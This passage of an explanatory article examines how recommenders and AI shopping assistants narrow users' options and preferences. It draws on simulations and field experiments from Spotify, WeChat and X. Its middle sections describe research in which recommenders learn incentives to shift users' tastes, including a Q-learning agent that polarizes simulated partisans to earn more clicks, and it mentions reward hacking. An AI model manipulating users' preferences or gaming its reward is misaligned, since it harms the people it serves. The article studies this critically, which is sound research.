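# How Recommenders and AI Assistants Narrow Users' Options and Preferences, and Which Standard Detects It

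## What does it mean for a system to narrow someone's options or preferences?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each one. Recommenders choose the posts in social media feeds, the next song or video on streaming services and the products on the front pages of online shops. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now do much the same in conversation. In both cases, software selects the small part of what exists that a person sees. The worry is that this narrows people's options, so that they come across less than they otherwise would, or their preferences, so that they come to want fewer kinds of things.

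The name "recommender systems" goes back to 1997, when Paul Resnick and Hal Varian used it to introduce a special section of a computing journal. Tapestry, an earlier system from Xerox PARC, let people record their reactions to documents so that others could filter by them. 4TU.Ethics' *The Baptism of “Recommender Systems”* (2026) argues that the name presents the software as a helpful adviser and draws attention away from its influence, which a name like "preference shapers" would have emphasized.

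### How a recommender fills a feed

A recommender starts from a pool of items that can run to billions. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) describes the usual steps for narrowing it. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough algorithm retrieves a few hundred to a few thousand candidates that might suit that person at that moment. Another model then scores each candidate, and the top scorers make up the slate, the short list that the user sees. Many systems also reorder the items so that one topic or source does not dominate. *Beyond Personalization*, a lecture by Neidhardt (2026), gave rough magnitudes of a billion items in the pool, a thousand candidates, a hundred after ranking and ten on the screen.

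The score typically reflects a prediction of what the user will do. The social network X released the code behind its main feed in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In its notes to the code, X (2026) lists fifteen responses that its model predicts for every candidate post, among them a like, a reply, a repost and a click, but also a block or a report. The score is a weighted sum of the probabilities:

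score = Σ (weight of response × probability of response)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces other researchers' simplified formula, which shows how much a post's rank depends on the weights. A like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, with deductions for probable clickbait, low-quality news and fake accounts. A post with a 20 percent chance of a like and no chance of anything else scores 0.2. A post with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a share scores 0.35, so it ranks higher.

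These measured responses are usually called engagement. Stray and colleagues define it as behavior that occurs in the ordinary use of a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation can fail, which is one reason platforms mix other signals into the score. The predictions come from the past behavior of the user and of similar users. If people with a history like Anna's watched a film to the end, the model raises its estimate that Anna will too. Anna's response to the slate then becomes data for the next one, and over many rounds this loop can reinforce even small preferences.

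### How an assistant does the same job

An assistant uses language to choose its short list. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, a product appears when ChatGPT finds it relevant to the user's intent, which it infers from the request and from context such as its memory of earlier conversations. In OpenAI's example, a person who has said they dislike clowns is shopping for goofy dog costumes. ChatGPT may leave out the clown costumes, though OpenAI acknowledges that this person might have been open to one. OpenAI also warns that not every available product will appear.

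So the assistant draws from a pool, estimates fit, shows a slate of product cards and alters the next slate based on the user's reply. It also lets people state their wants and complain in words. Neidhardt gives the example of a visitor to Vienna with two children, three hours, fifty euros and a chance of rain. An ordinary recommender returns a ranked list of attractions, while a generative one can return a few suitable attractions, an indoor alternative, a route and an explanation of the trade-offs.

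Assistants also summarize items, and a summary selects among the facts about each one. ChatGPT may shorten product titles and reduce reviews to common likes and dislikes, so a buyer can reject a lamp for a fault the summary mentions without learning of a strength it omits. The shopping tool described in OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* also asks the user questions, reads web pages and writes a personal buyer's guide. Some assistants also choose for the user. Neidhardt describes systems that search, compare, make the reservation and update the calendar in one run, so the user may see only one option, or none. According to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 54 percent of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 percent trusted it to handle transactions for them.

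### Catalogue, slate, choice and want

People who complain about narrowing often don't distinguish between what the catalogue contains, what the system shows, what the user chooses and what the user wants. Any one of these can shrink while the other three stay the same.

Maria is an imaginary subscriber to a film service. If the service loses the rights to two thousand old westerns that it never showed her and she never looked for or cared about, her catalogue shrinks but nothing else about her viewing changes. Now suppose the catalogue stays whole, but her slate no longer includes the documentaries she scrolls past every evening, meaning to watch one some day. She still chooses the same comedies and would still like to see the documentaries, so only her slate has narrowed.

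A slate can narrow a good deal before the loss shows in users' behavior, because they choose so few of its items. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, model mathematically how users typically consume only a few of the items they see. In the model, a system recommends a varied slate when it accounts for this limit and a more uniform one when it doesn't. Someone with time for one film gains little from being offered a second that is much like the first, but a different film may suit them if the first doesn't.

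Maria's choices can also narrow while her options and wants stay the same. Suppose a new baby leaves her only half an hour a night to watch, so she now picks only short comedies from the same slate. Her wants might also narrow without any outward sign. She might lose interest in everything except thrillers but keep watching the same mix of films because she watches with her family.

The hard part for software is distinguishing what people want from what they choose, since a recommender mostly records choices. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that a user might reply to a post out of anger or watch addictive videos out of temptation. Brown imagines stopping at a video for twelve seconds and lists six explanations that would all produce the same data, including that he enjoys such videos and would like more, that it caught his eye but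 he thinks it a waste of time, that he hate-watched it, and that his spouse was talking to him and he wasn't watching.

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, rather than in what the user sees or chooses. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that preferences shape behavior, but that behavior often comes first and creates new preferences. If they are right, a system that only steers clicks may also change what users want, and its designers could not defend it by saying that it leaves preferences alone.

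We can also distinguish nominal options from effective ones. Nominal options are everything a user may choose, such as the whole catalogue. Effective options are those the user can in practice find, understand and take up, given time, skill and what the system shows. They can include items outside the slate, because users can also search. But search works best for people who already know what to ask for, and as Stray and colleagues note, nobody can type a query for a news event they have not heard of. Neidhardt cites a 2018 report that recommendations drove over 70 percent of viewing time on YouTube. On a platform where users rely on recommendations that heavily, an item that vanishes from every slate is an effective option for relatively few people, even though everyone may still choose it.

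### Why some narrowing is the service

Nobody can inspect a million items. At ten seconds each, it would take about 2,800 hours, close to a year of eight-hour days. In *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi describe the recommender's task as reducing the options to a number that users can evaluate, while suggesting new things they might find useful. They say some transactions would never happen without that help. OpenAI makes the same case for its assistant in *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT*, promising to do in seconds what used to take hours of searching.

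A slate of ten recommendations can widen a person's effective options compared with an unsorted collection, but may narrow them compared with a more varied slate of ten. A claim that a system narrows someone's options is therefore incomplete without a stated comparison. Claims about preferences also need a baseline for measuring the system's influence, either a set of preferences or a course of change in them, because tastes change without any software. A student who tries five instruments and settles on the cello wants fewer things than before, and few people would call that a loss.

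Milano and colleagues object that the usual view of recommendation as predicting what users prefer neglects where preferences come from and how malleable they are. The objection is fair, but shaping preferences does not in itself make a system bad, since music teachers shape their students' preferences too. Judging which kinds of narrowing harm a person requires some view of what is good for them.

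### Two standards

On the idealized-preference standard, what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if fully informed and thinking clearly. The standard is meant to handle cases where people get exactly what they want and are worse off for it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* credits the philosopher Henry Sidgwick with proposing to count informed desires instead of actual ones. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information version very influential but argues that it is unworkable. Franklin and colleagues list typical ideal conditions as rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time to ponder. A feed meets the standard if the user would, under such conditions, want the slate they get and the tastes they have.

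The range-of-options criterion comes from the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. In this approach, a functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well informed. In Crooked Timber's *Functionings and capabilities* (2014), travelling is a functioning and the real opportunity to travel is the matching capability. A person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings they are really able to achieve and choose among. Formal permission is not enough because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* explains, whether someone can turn resources into a functioning depends on personal, social and environmental conditions. The criterion is whether a system widens or narrows the capability set, whatever the person currently prefers. For a news feed, one would ask whether readers could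 become well informed about local politics with the time and skills they have, even if they don't want to.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a feed has ten slots a day and draws on five categories of item, A to E. At first each category gets two slots. A year later A gets nine and B gets one. The user can still find everything in all five categories by searching. A category's click probability is the chance that the user clicks an item from it when that item fills a slot. In the example, these probabilities follow what the user wants, though no real platform could take that for granted.

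| Category | Slots at first | Click probability | Expected clicks | Slots a year later | Click probability | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 9 | 0.80 | 7.2 |
| B | 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 3.6 | 10 | | 7.6 |

Each category's expected clicks are its slots multiplied by its click probability, and the daily total rises from 3.6 to 7.6 over the year. The catalogue doesn't change, so the user's nominal options stay the same, but the slate shrinks from five categories to two. A's share of the expected clicks rises from a sixth to about 95 percent. The user's preferences also change. A began as the user's fourth favorite of the five categories and is now far ahead, while the appeal of every other category has dropped.

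Neither the new slate nor the new tastes alone would have raised the clicks. The new slate, with nine slots of A and one of B, would have drawn 3.2 clicks a day (9 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.50) from the user at the start, and the old even slate would draw 2.9 from the same user a year later.

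## How can a system trained on clicks come to change what people want?

Clicks on the imaginary feed rose only because the user's tastes moved along with the slate. A recommender sets the slate but can't directly control tastes. Researchers have described two ways it could still change them. In the first, the system serves whatever the user is most likely to click, and tastes shift as a by-product because people come to like what they click on. In the second, training rewards the system for clicks that come much later, and changing the user's tastes is one way to get them.

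### A loop without foresight

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) distinguish filter bubbles from echo chambers, terms people often use interchangeably. They call it a filter bubble when the system selects limited content, and an echo chamber when repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a user's interest.

In their model, a user has a level of interest in each item, written μ, which is positive for things the user likes and negative for things the user doesn't. An "item" can also be a whole category, such as cooking videos. In their simulation, the probability of a click depends on the interest:

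probability of a click = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

An interest of 0 gives a 50 percent chance of a click, an interest of 1 gives 73 percent and an interest of 2 gives 88 percent. Each time the system shows the item, the interest moves by a step δ, whose size depends on the item:

new μ = old μ + δ, if the user clicks

new μ = old μ − δ, if the user does not click

If the step is 0.01 and the interest is 1, the interest has a 73 percent chance of rising and a 27 percent chance of falling, so it rises by about 0.0046 per showing on average. Each rise makes the next click, and therefore another rise, slightly more likely. An interest of −1 falls at the same average rate. A user who starts at exactly 0 has no leaning either way, but a chance run of clicks or non-clicks can start one.

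Jiang and colleagues call the end result degeneracy. They measure how far a user's interests have moved from their starting point by squaring the change in each item's μ, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Interests are weakly degenerate if this distance is certain to pass any limit eventually, even if it later shrinks. They are strongly degenerate if the distance passes every limit and stays beyond it.

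The conditions for this are mild for an item that the system keeps showing forever. Apart from a technical condition, weak degeneracy requires only a threshold above which the interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires a limit on the size of a single step, and extreme interests must keep moving outward on average by at least some fixed amount. The click rule meets all these conditions when δ is positive. Real interests are finite, but the theorems carry over to a bounded scale, where a degenerating interest approaches the ends.

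To see what the recommender contributes, Jiang and colleagues simulated a system that showed a user five items from a pool of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. The user's starting interests lay between −1 and 1, so the first click probabilities ranged from 27 to 73 percent. They compared five algorithms, listed here from the fastest degeneration to the slowest.

| Algorithm | How it picks the five items |
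|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | The largest steps δ, meaning the items on which interest moves fastest |
| Oracle | The highest current interests, which it has exactly |
| Thompson sampling | The highest random draws from its estimates of each item's click rate |
| Upper confidence bound | The highest average click rates, with a bonus for items it has seldom shown |
| Random | By lot |

Under every algorithm except the random one, both the slate and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. Random recommendations also made interests drift, but much more slowly. Some of the simulated items had negative steps, meaning that each click lowered the user's interest, as with things people tire of. Interest in these items keeps getting pulled back toward zero, so they meet only the weaker condition. Jiang and colleagues' claim that interest in every item goes to an extreme is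 therefore too strong by their own theorems.

The oracle narrows interests faster than the two learning algorithms because it makes no mistakes about what the user likes now. It shows the user's five favorites, which get the most clicks. Those clicks raise the user's interest in the same five items, so the oracle shows them again. A less accurate system sometimes shows another item instead, which reinforces the favorites less. Under random selection, each item appears in only one step out of twenty. If real users resemble this simulated one, ordinary improvements in click prediction would make the problem worse.

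Jiang and colleagues added noise to the oracle's scores and found that a small amount made interests degenerate faster. Without noise, the oracle tends to keep recommending the items that happened to rank highest at the start, which aren't always the ones with the largest steps. With some noise, an item with a larger step occasionally gets onto the slate, collects clicks and climbs until its score is high enough to keep it there without the noise. Exploration lets a recommender discover what else a person might like, so it can also find the tastes that grow fastest. Adding still more noise slows degeneration again because the slate becomes too mixed.

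Adding new items to the pool can prevent degeneration. In a fixed pool, at least one item must be shown infinitely often. If new items keep arriving at a steady rate, the system can limit how often it shows each one. In the simulation, growth that slowed over time was enough to prevent degeneration under random selection and nearly enough under the upper confidence bound, which must try every new item. Thompson sampling needed steady growth. The two oracles degenerated at every growth rate tested because they kept choosing the same items.

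YouTube receives new videos all the time, but they don't necessarily enlarge the pool. If a user's interest is in categories rather than individual videos, recommending a new chess video amounts to showing them chess again.

All of this assumes that clicking on an item increases interest in it, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes interests directly. They also treat items as independent, so a growing interest in chess doesn't reduce interest in cooking.

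### How a long view can creep into training

Unlike the other four algorithms, the optimal oracle selects items by how fast tastes change. No real recommender starts with that information, but one could learn something like it if its training gave credit for the later effects of a recommendation.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. They call a change that a system causes in its own incoming data "auto-induced distributional shift". In recommendation, this can happen when individual users' interests change, or when some kinds of users leave and others stay. Such a shift isn't necessarily bad, since a good collision alarm also changes its own data when drivers hear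 it and brake.

Krueger and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behavior when that behavior would improve its score. They call the incentive revealed if the system would learn the behavior given ample training, and hidden if it still would not. A system may not pursue even a revealed incentive, for instance because the behavior is too hard to learn. A myopic system, which learns only from the immediate response to each recommendation, may have an incentive to change its users, but this kind of training keeps the incentive hidden.

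Krueger and colleagues found that this protection is easy to lose. In one test, an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next move. Agents trained only for the present reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training they almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop, in which many agents learn side by side and copies of the best-scoring fifth periodically replace the worst-scoring fifth. Many agents then cooperated, even though the reward had not changed.

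Krueger and colleagues got a similar result with a toy news recommender. Seeing an article always raised simulated users' interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the environment, so the experiment shows only that a change in training can increase it. They also tried moving the learners between environments so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

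When a company trains its model on immediate clicks but keeps whichever version holds users longest in a live trial, the trial adds an outer loop of selection. If one version happens to shift users' tastes in a profitable direction, the trial could favor it even though nobody intended to change those tastes.

### From recommendation to preference to reward

Reinforcement learning makes later effects part of the goal from the start. An agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the state changes. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that determines its action in each state, to increase the total reward over many steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe recommendation in these terms. The state is a record of recent recommendations and the user's responses, the action is the next recommendation,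 and the reward is usually a click or a like. A discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count:

total reward = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0, only the next response counts, and the agent has nothing to gain from changing anyone's tastes. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, γ is 0.999, so a click thirty steps away counts 97 percent as much as a click now.

They analyze the incentives with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and whose symbols distinguish decisions, facts about the world and rewards. In one of their examples, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because he saw his friends in the photos. The recommender has identical records of them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.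 The diagram therefore needs a variable for the preferences behind the clicks, in addition to the record of clicks. It also needs an arrow from earlier recommendations to those preferences, because what people read can change what interests them.

With that arrow in place, a recommendation can lead to reward along two kinds of path:

recommendation → recorded response → reward

recommendation → later preferences → later recorded response → later reward

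Designers want the agent to use the upper path. The lower path gives the agent an "instrumental control incentive" over the user's preferences, as Kasirzadeh and Evans call it, following earlier work on agents' incentives. If the agent can also move those preferences in a direction that raises its expected reward, it has an instrumental goal to do so. "Goal" here describes the structure of the problem without implying awareness or intent.

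They call user tampering *learnable* for a recommender if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences at some point. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its policy recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Tampering can be learnable without any actual system having learned it.

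The definition of exploitation includes cases where the user ends up no worse off, so showing that a recommender tampers in this sense does not show that it does harm. For example, a music service would meet the definition if it played easy jazz first because that makes listeners fonder of difficult jazz later.

Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering as transition tampering. The user's response determines the recommender's score, but a click earns the same reward before and after the user's tastes change. Only the probability of a click changes, and the theory treats that probability as part of the environment's transition function. User tampering therefore differs from what AI safety researchers call reward function tampering, where an agent alters the rule that turns outcomes into rewards.

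The classification matters because several known remedies for reward tampering don't work for recommenders. They assume that the hidden quantity, here the user's preferences, leaves no trace in the next state. A recommender's state consists largely of such traces, and without them the recommender could not learn which recommendations work. Another remedy would reward the system for the responses predicted by a model of the user's preferences, whatever the user does. This could work in principle, but someone who became interested in politics on their own would continue to see little of it until the model reflected the change. The model would have to track natural changes in taste while ignoring those the system caused. Proposals to penalize recommenders for shifting preferences face the same difficulty.

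### A recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a standard algorithm would take this opportunity. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns one point per click. The five users are sets of click probabilities:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
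|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Preferences change by a single rule. When a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the probability cannot exceed 0.75. The same rule raises a right-wing user's probability of clicking on right-wing articles after they get a left-wing one. The centrist's preferences do not change.

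The algorithm is Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and corrects its estimates as it learns. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the plain version over the neural-network version common in industry because the plain one provably converges on the best policy, so it should find tampering if tampering increases total reward at all. After training on randomly chosen users, they ran the finished policy for 10,000 evaluation episodes with each of the five users.

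With left-wing users, the policy spends most of the first quarter of the episode recommending centrist and left-wing articles, and the users' responses indicate which type they are. In the second quarter it mainly recommends right-wing articles, which these users seldom click. For the rest of the episode it mostly recommends left-wing articles, which they now click more often than before. Right-wing users get the same pattern with left and right reversed. The centrist user gets recommendations close to their initial preferences, since polarizing content would not bring more clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested the policy on four users who were not in its training, including an extreme version of each side, and found the same three phases.

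A rough calculation shows how recommending right-wing articles first can increase total clicks. Suppose each one raises the strong-left user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by 8 percent of its current value. Eight of them raise it from 0.40 to about 0.74. Each right-wing article gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing article would have at the start, a loss of 2.4 across all eight. Over the last 15 recommendations, the higher probability adds about 5.1 expected clicks.

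The learned policy earned hardly more reward than a much cruder one, though. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a baseline that has no strategy for changing preferences. It recommends at random for the first ten steps and then keeps recommending the source with the best record so far. Yet whenever they retrained the Q-learning agent, it learned to tamper again, so a small advantage in reward seems to be enough to produce tampering. About a third of the baseline's random recommendations to a left-wing user are right-wing, and these also polarize the user, though by accident.

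The experiment's main limit is that its designers built the polarizing response into the simulated users. They took the idea from field research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization, but they call their version greatly simplified and don't claim that it reproduces real behavior. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can learn to exploit this response if people react this way, but it doesn't test whether they do.

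These simulations also differ sharply in their assumptions about users. Jiang and colleagues assume that users grow fonder of what they click on, while Krueger and colleagues assume that users grow fonder of whatever they see. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, partisans grow fonder of their own side when they see the other. Showing opposing views might therefore broaden one person's taste and harden another's, so a designer who wanted to protect users would need experiments with real people to learn which assumption is closest to the truth.

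### Individual and collective diversity

Newer simulations follow many users at once and start from records of real behavior. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories to simulate two years of shopping, with monthly retraining of the recommender. It compares seven algorithms and varies the adoption rate, which is the share of purchases that shoppers take from the recommender's list of 20. For the other purchases, shoppers choose among popular items, items they have bought before and some unfamiliar ones.

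For most algorithms, individual diversity rose with adoption while collective diversity fell. Barlacchi and colleagues measured both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when nearly all go to one item. From no adoption to full adoption, the average individual coefficient fell by 11 to 35 percent, depending on the algorithm, so individuals' purchases tended to become more evenly spread. Across all shoppers, purchases became more concentrated, and collective diversity fell by up to 28 percent. Only NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm, left collective diversity roughly unchanged.

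Suppose ten shoppers each make ten purchases. Each buys their own favorite product nine times and the same bestseller once. A recommender then leads each shopper to buy the favorite and the bestseller five times each. Each shopper's purchases are now evenly split between the two products, but the bestseller's share of all purchases has risen from 10 to 50 percent.

Nobody in this example has tried anything new, which exposes a weakness in the measure. The individual coefficient covers only the products a person has bought, so it measures how evenly their purchases are spread across those products, not how many different products they buy. Barlacchi and colleagues say that the apparent rise in individual diversity mostly reflects repeated purchases of a few popular items. Their result is therefore not evidence that recommenders broaden people's tastes.

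The same group revised its account in Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, which adds listening records from the music service Last.fm. Individual consumption was again generally more even at higher adoption rates after two simulated years. But when they held adoption fixed and followed users from month to month, individual diversity fell throughout, with every algorithm and in both datasets. They conclude that the individual gain is an artifact of comparing different adoption rates at a single moment.

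They attribute the decline to the feedback loop, but the decline appeared at every adoption rate they tested, including zero. A recommender whose suggestions nobody takes can't narrow anyone's consumption, so at least part of the decline must come from the simulated users' own habits, such as going back to what they bought before. The evidence on collective concentration is better, at least for shopping. With one algorithm, the collective coefficient on the Amazon data rose from 0.71 without adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. The changes on Last.fm were mild.

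*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2025) simulated a feedback loop and then tested it with 1,534 US residents. For each of four political topics, participants picked one article from a ranked list of ten and said whether they would like or share it. Their responses changed the ranking for later participants. In one condition, everyone shared a ranking based on clicks alone. In the other, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants had separate rankings, and a like or share counted a hundred times as much as a click.

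With separate rankings and heavily weighted likes, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked about 20 percent more on extreme articles from their own side and 15 to 20 percent less on centrist articles. In an earlier round with 432 people, those with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30 to 40 percent for others. This may explain the shift, because heavy weights on likes and shares move the articles they choose up the list, where other people click on them more and push them up further.

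D'Ignazi and colleagues measured participants' clicks but not their attitudes. Each participant saw only one list per topic, so the loop had little opportunity to change anyone's preferences, but the ranking still narrowed what people chose.

### What deployed recommenders optimize

Jiang and colleagues' loop requires only a system that predicts clicks and shows users the items they are most likely to click, and much of the industry uses such systems. According to *RecoMind* (2025), supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict recorded responses, is still the widely used approach, and moving an existing system to reinforcement learning is costly and risky.

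Some very large platforms now use reinforcement learning. The Chinese video company Kuaishou uses it in a recommender called OneRec, which handled a quarter of the requests on its main apps, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system for Kuaishou's shopping services that serves more than 400 million people a day.

However, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning does not necessarily plan ahead. In OneMall, the reward comes from the ranking model, which scores the recommendations. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, say that deployed systems such as OneRec in effect learn to agree with their ranking model and do not optimize long-term reward. Such a system has much less incentive to change a user's tastes for later reward than the agent in Kasirzadeh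 and Evans's simulation. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) names a different risk, reward hacking, in which the recommender learns to score well with the reward model without serving users better.

Matveev and colleagues trained a music recommender to maximize likes and listening over a whole session, but they tested it on recorded data rather than live users. They list several obstacles to deployment, including sparse feedback, uncertainty about what to reward and the difficulty of evaluating a new policy from old data.

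At least one system with a longer horizon has reached live users. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a method that Kuaishou built to increase the long-term value of the relationship between viewers and creators. In a 2024 trial on a live-streaming feed, the company assigned it to more than 20 million users, and revenue rose by 38.64 percent. A later trial on short videos raised average watch time by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent. User tampering could produce gains like these, but so could better matching of viewers with creators, without any change in the viewers' tastes or the creators' styles.

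## Do recommenders in use narrow what people encounter and want?

Kuaishou's trials measured watch time and revenue, but other field experiments have measured variety and opinion. In a field experiment, a platform or research team randomly assigns real users to different versions of a recommender. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so if one group later reads, buys or believes something different, the version it got is the likely cause. Researchers don't have to assume, as they do in a simulation, that people grow fonder of what they click on.

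In most of the experiments, researchers counted clicks, plays or purchases. In some they saved what appeared on users' screens, and in a few they asked people for their opinions.

### What appears on the screen

The Chinese messaging app WeChat has a channel called Top Stories that recommends articles. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) compared two ways of choosing those articles, in an experiment on 2,141,267 users over two weeks in January 2022. A third of the users got articles that an algorithm picked for them. The rest got articles that their contacts had shared, newest first, and half of this second group could also see which contacts had shared each article.

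WeChat labels every article with one of 60 topics. Huang and colleagues counted an article as new to a user if the user had not clicked on any article with the same label in the previous month. By this measure, articles from contacts were about 1.3 percent more likely to be new than articles from the algorithm. So the algorithm slightly narrowed what people encountered, compared with what their contacts would have shown them.

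But the articles people clicked on were 2.8 percent more likely to cover a topic new to them when the algorithm had picked the articles than when contacts had shared them anonymously. Users in every group preferred familiar topics, and their odds of clicking on an article were about half as high if its topic was new to them. The algorithm weakened this preference, probably because it could search a large pool for the few unfamiliar articles a particular person would enjoy, while contacts share whatever they like themselves.

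Huang and colleagues take their results as a challenge to the idea of filter bubbles, but their measure can overstate how much novelty the algorithm provides. It compares each click only with the user's clicks in the month before the experiment, not with earlier clicks during it. A user who discovered motor racing on the first day and read about nothing else for two weeks would get a high novelty score.

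On X, the algorithm changed the mix of posts much more. Users can choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they follow and an algorithmic feed, which reorders those posts, hides some and adds others from accounts they don't follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. News organizations wrote about 27 percent of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11 percent in the algorithmic feeds. Entertainment accounts had a larger share in the algorithmic feeds (52 percent, compared with 42 percent in the chronological feeds), as did political activists (27 percent, compared with 22 percent).

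Whether that feed is narrower depends on what you count. It includes accounts the user never chose, but someone who relies on it for news will see less than half as many posts from news organizations.

### Personalized podcasts on Spotify

The best-known experiment on choice ran at Spotify in spring 2019, when the company was adding podcasts to its music service. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, analyzed data on 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks, all of them had a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. For one group, a neural network picked podcasts it predicted each user would follow, based mainly on the music they played. The other group got the ten podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country.

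Personalization increased podcast streams per user by 28.90 percent. All of the increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly less.

Holtz and colleagues measured variety by sorting podcasts into 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, and calculating the entropy of each person's listening. Entropy is zero if all listening falls into one category and rises as listening spreads evenly over more. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5 percent lower in the personalized group. This comparison could be biased because personalization also affected who listened at all, but a separate estimate for people who would have listened either way was almost the same, at 11.3 percent.

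While each listener's variety fell, listeners became more different from one another, by about 6 percent on another measure. For example, a jazz fan and a heavy metal fan choosing from a list of popular podcasts might both pick the same comedy show and the same news show. From personalized lists, the jazz fan might pick two shows about music history and the metal fan two about video games. Each would then listen to one kind of podcast instead of two, and they would have no shows in common.

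In the same data, average variety across all users was 21 percent higher in the personalized group if people who played no podcasts are counted as having zero variety. The average was higher because personalization led more people to start listening, even though it narrowed the selection for those who would have listened anyway.

After the two weeks, Holtz and colleagues kept watching until the middle of July. The differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared.

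This fading is the best evidence in the experiment about what people wanted, as opposed to what they chose. If the personalized shelf had given people a lasting taste for fewer kinds of podcasts, they should have kept choosing those kinds afterwards, either from whatever Spotify showed them next or by searching. If the shelf had only made some podcasts easier to pick, the difference should have ended when the shelf did. The data fit the second explanation better. The differences also faded in streams that started from search and other parts of the app, where people were more likely to be looking for something they already had in mind.

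During the experiment itself, people in the personalized group also streamed 10.5 percent more podcasts from those other parts of the app. The variety of listeners' streams there was 3.3 percent lower, compared with 17.7 percent lower on the home page. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations could affect preferences. But some listeners may have found a show on the home page and later returned to it through search, which would contribute to these differences without any change in taste.

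Two features of the experiment weaken the evidence that tastes did not change. The shelf disappeared as soon as a user had played or followed a podcast, so the people who responded to it had very little exposure. According to an appendix of *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Spotify also briefly removed the shelf from the app after the experiment to prepare it for regular use. If both groups later got the same personalized shelf, the gap could have closed because the comparison group's listening narrowed too, rather than because the first group's widened again. The experiment still makes it unlikely that two weeks of recommendations had a large and lasting effect on taste. Holtz and colleagues say they could not measure the effect of long exposure.

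### Shops, films and serials

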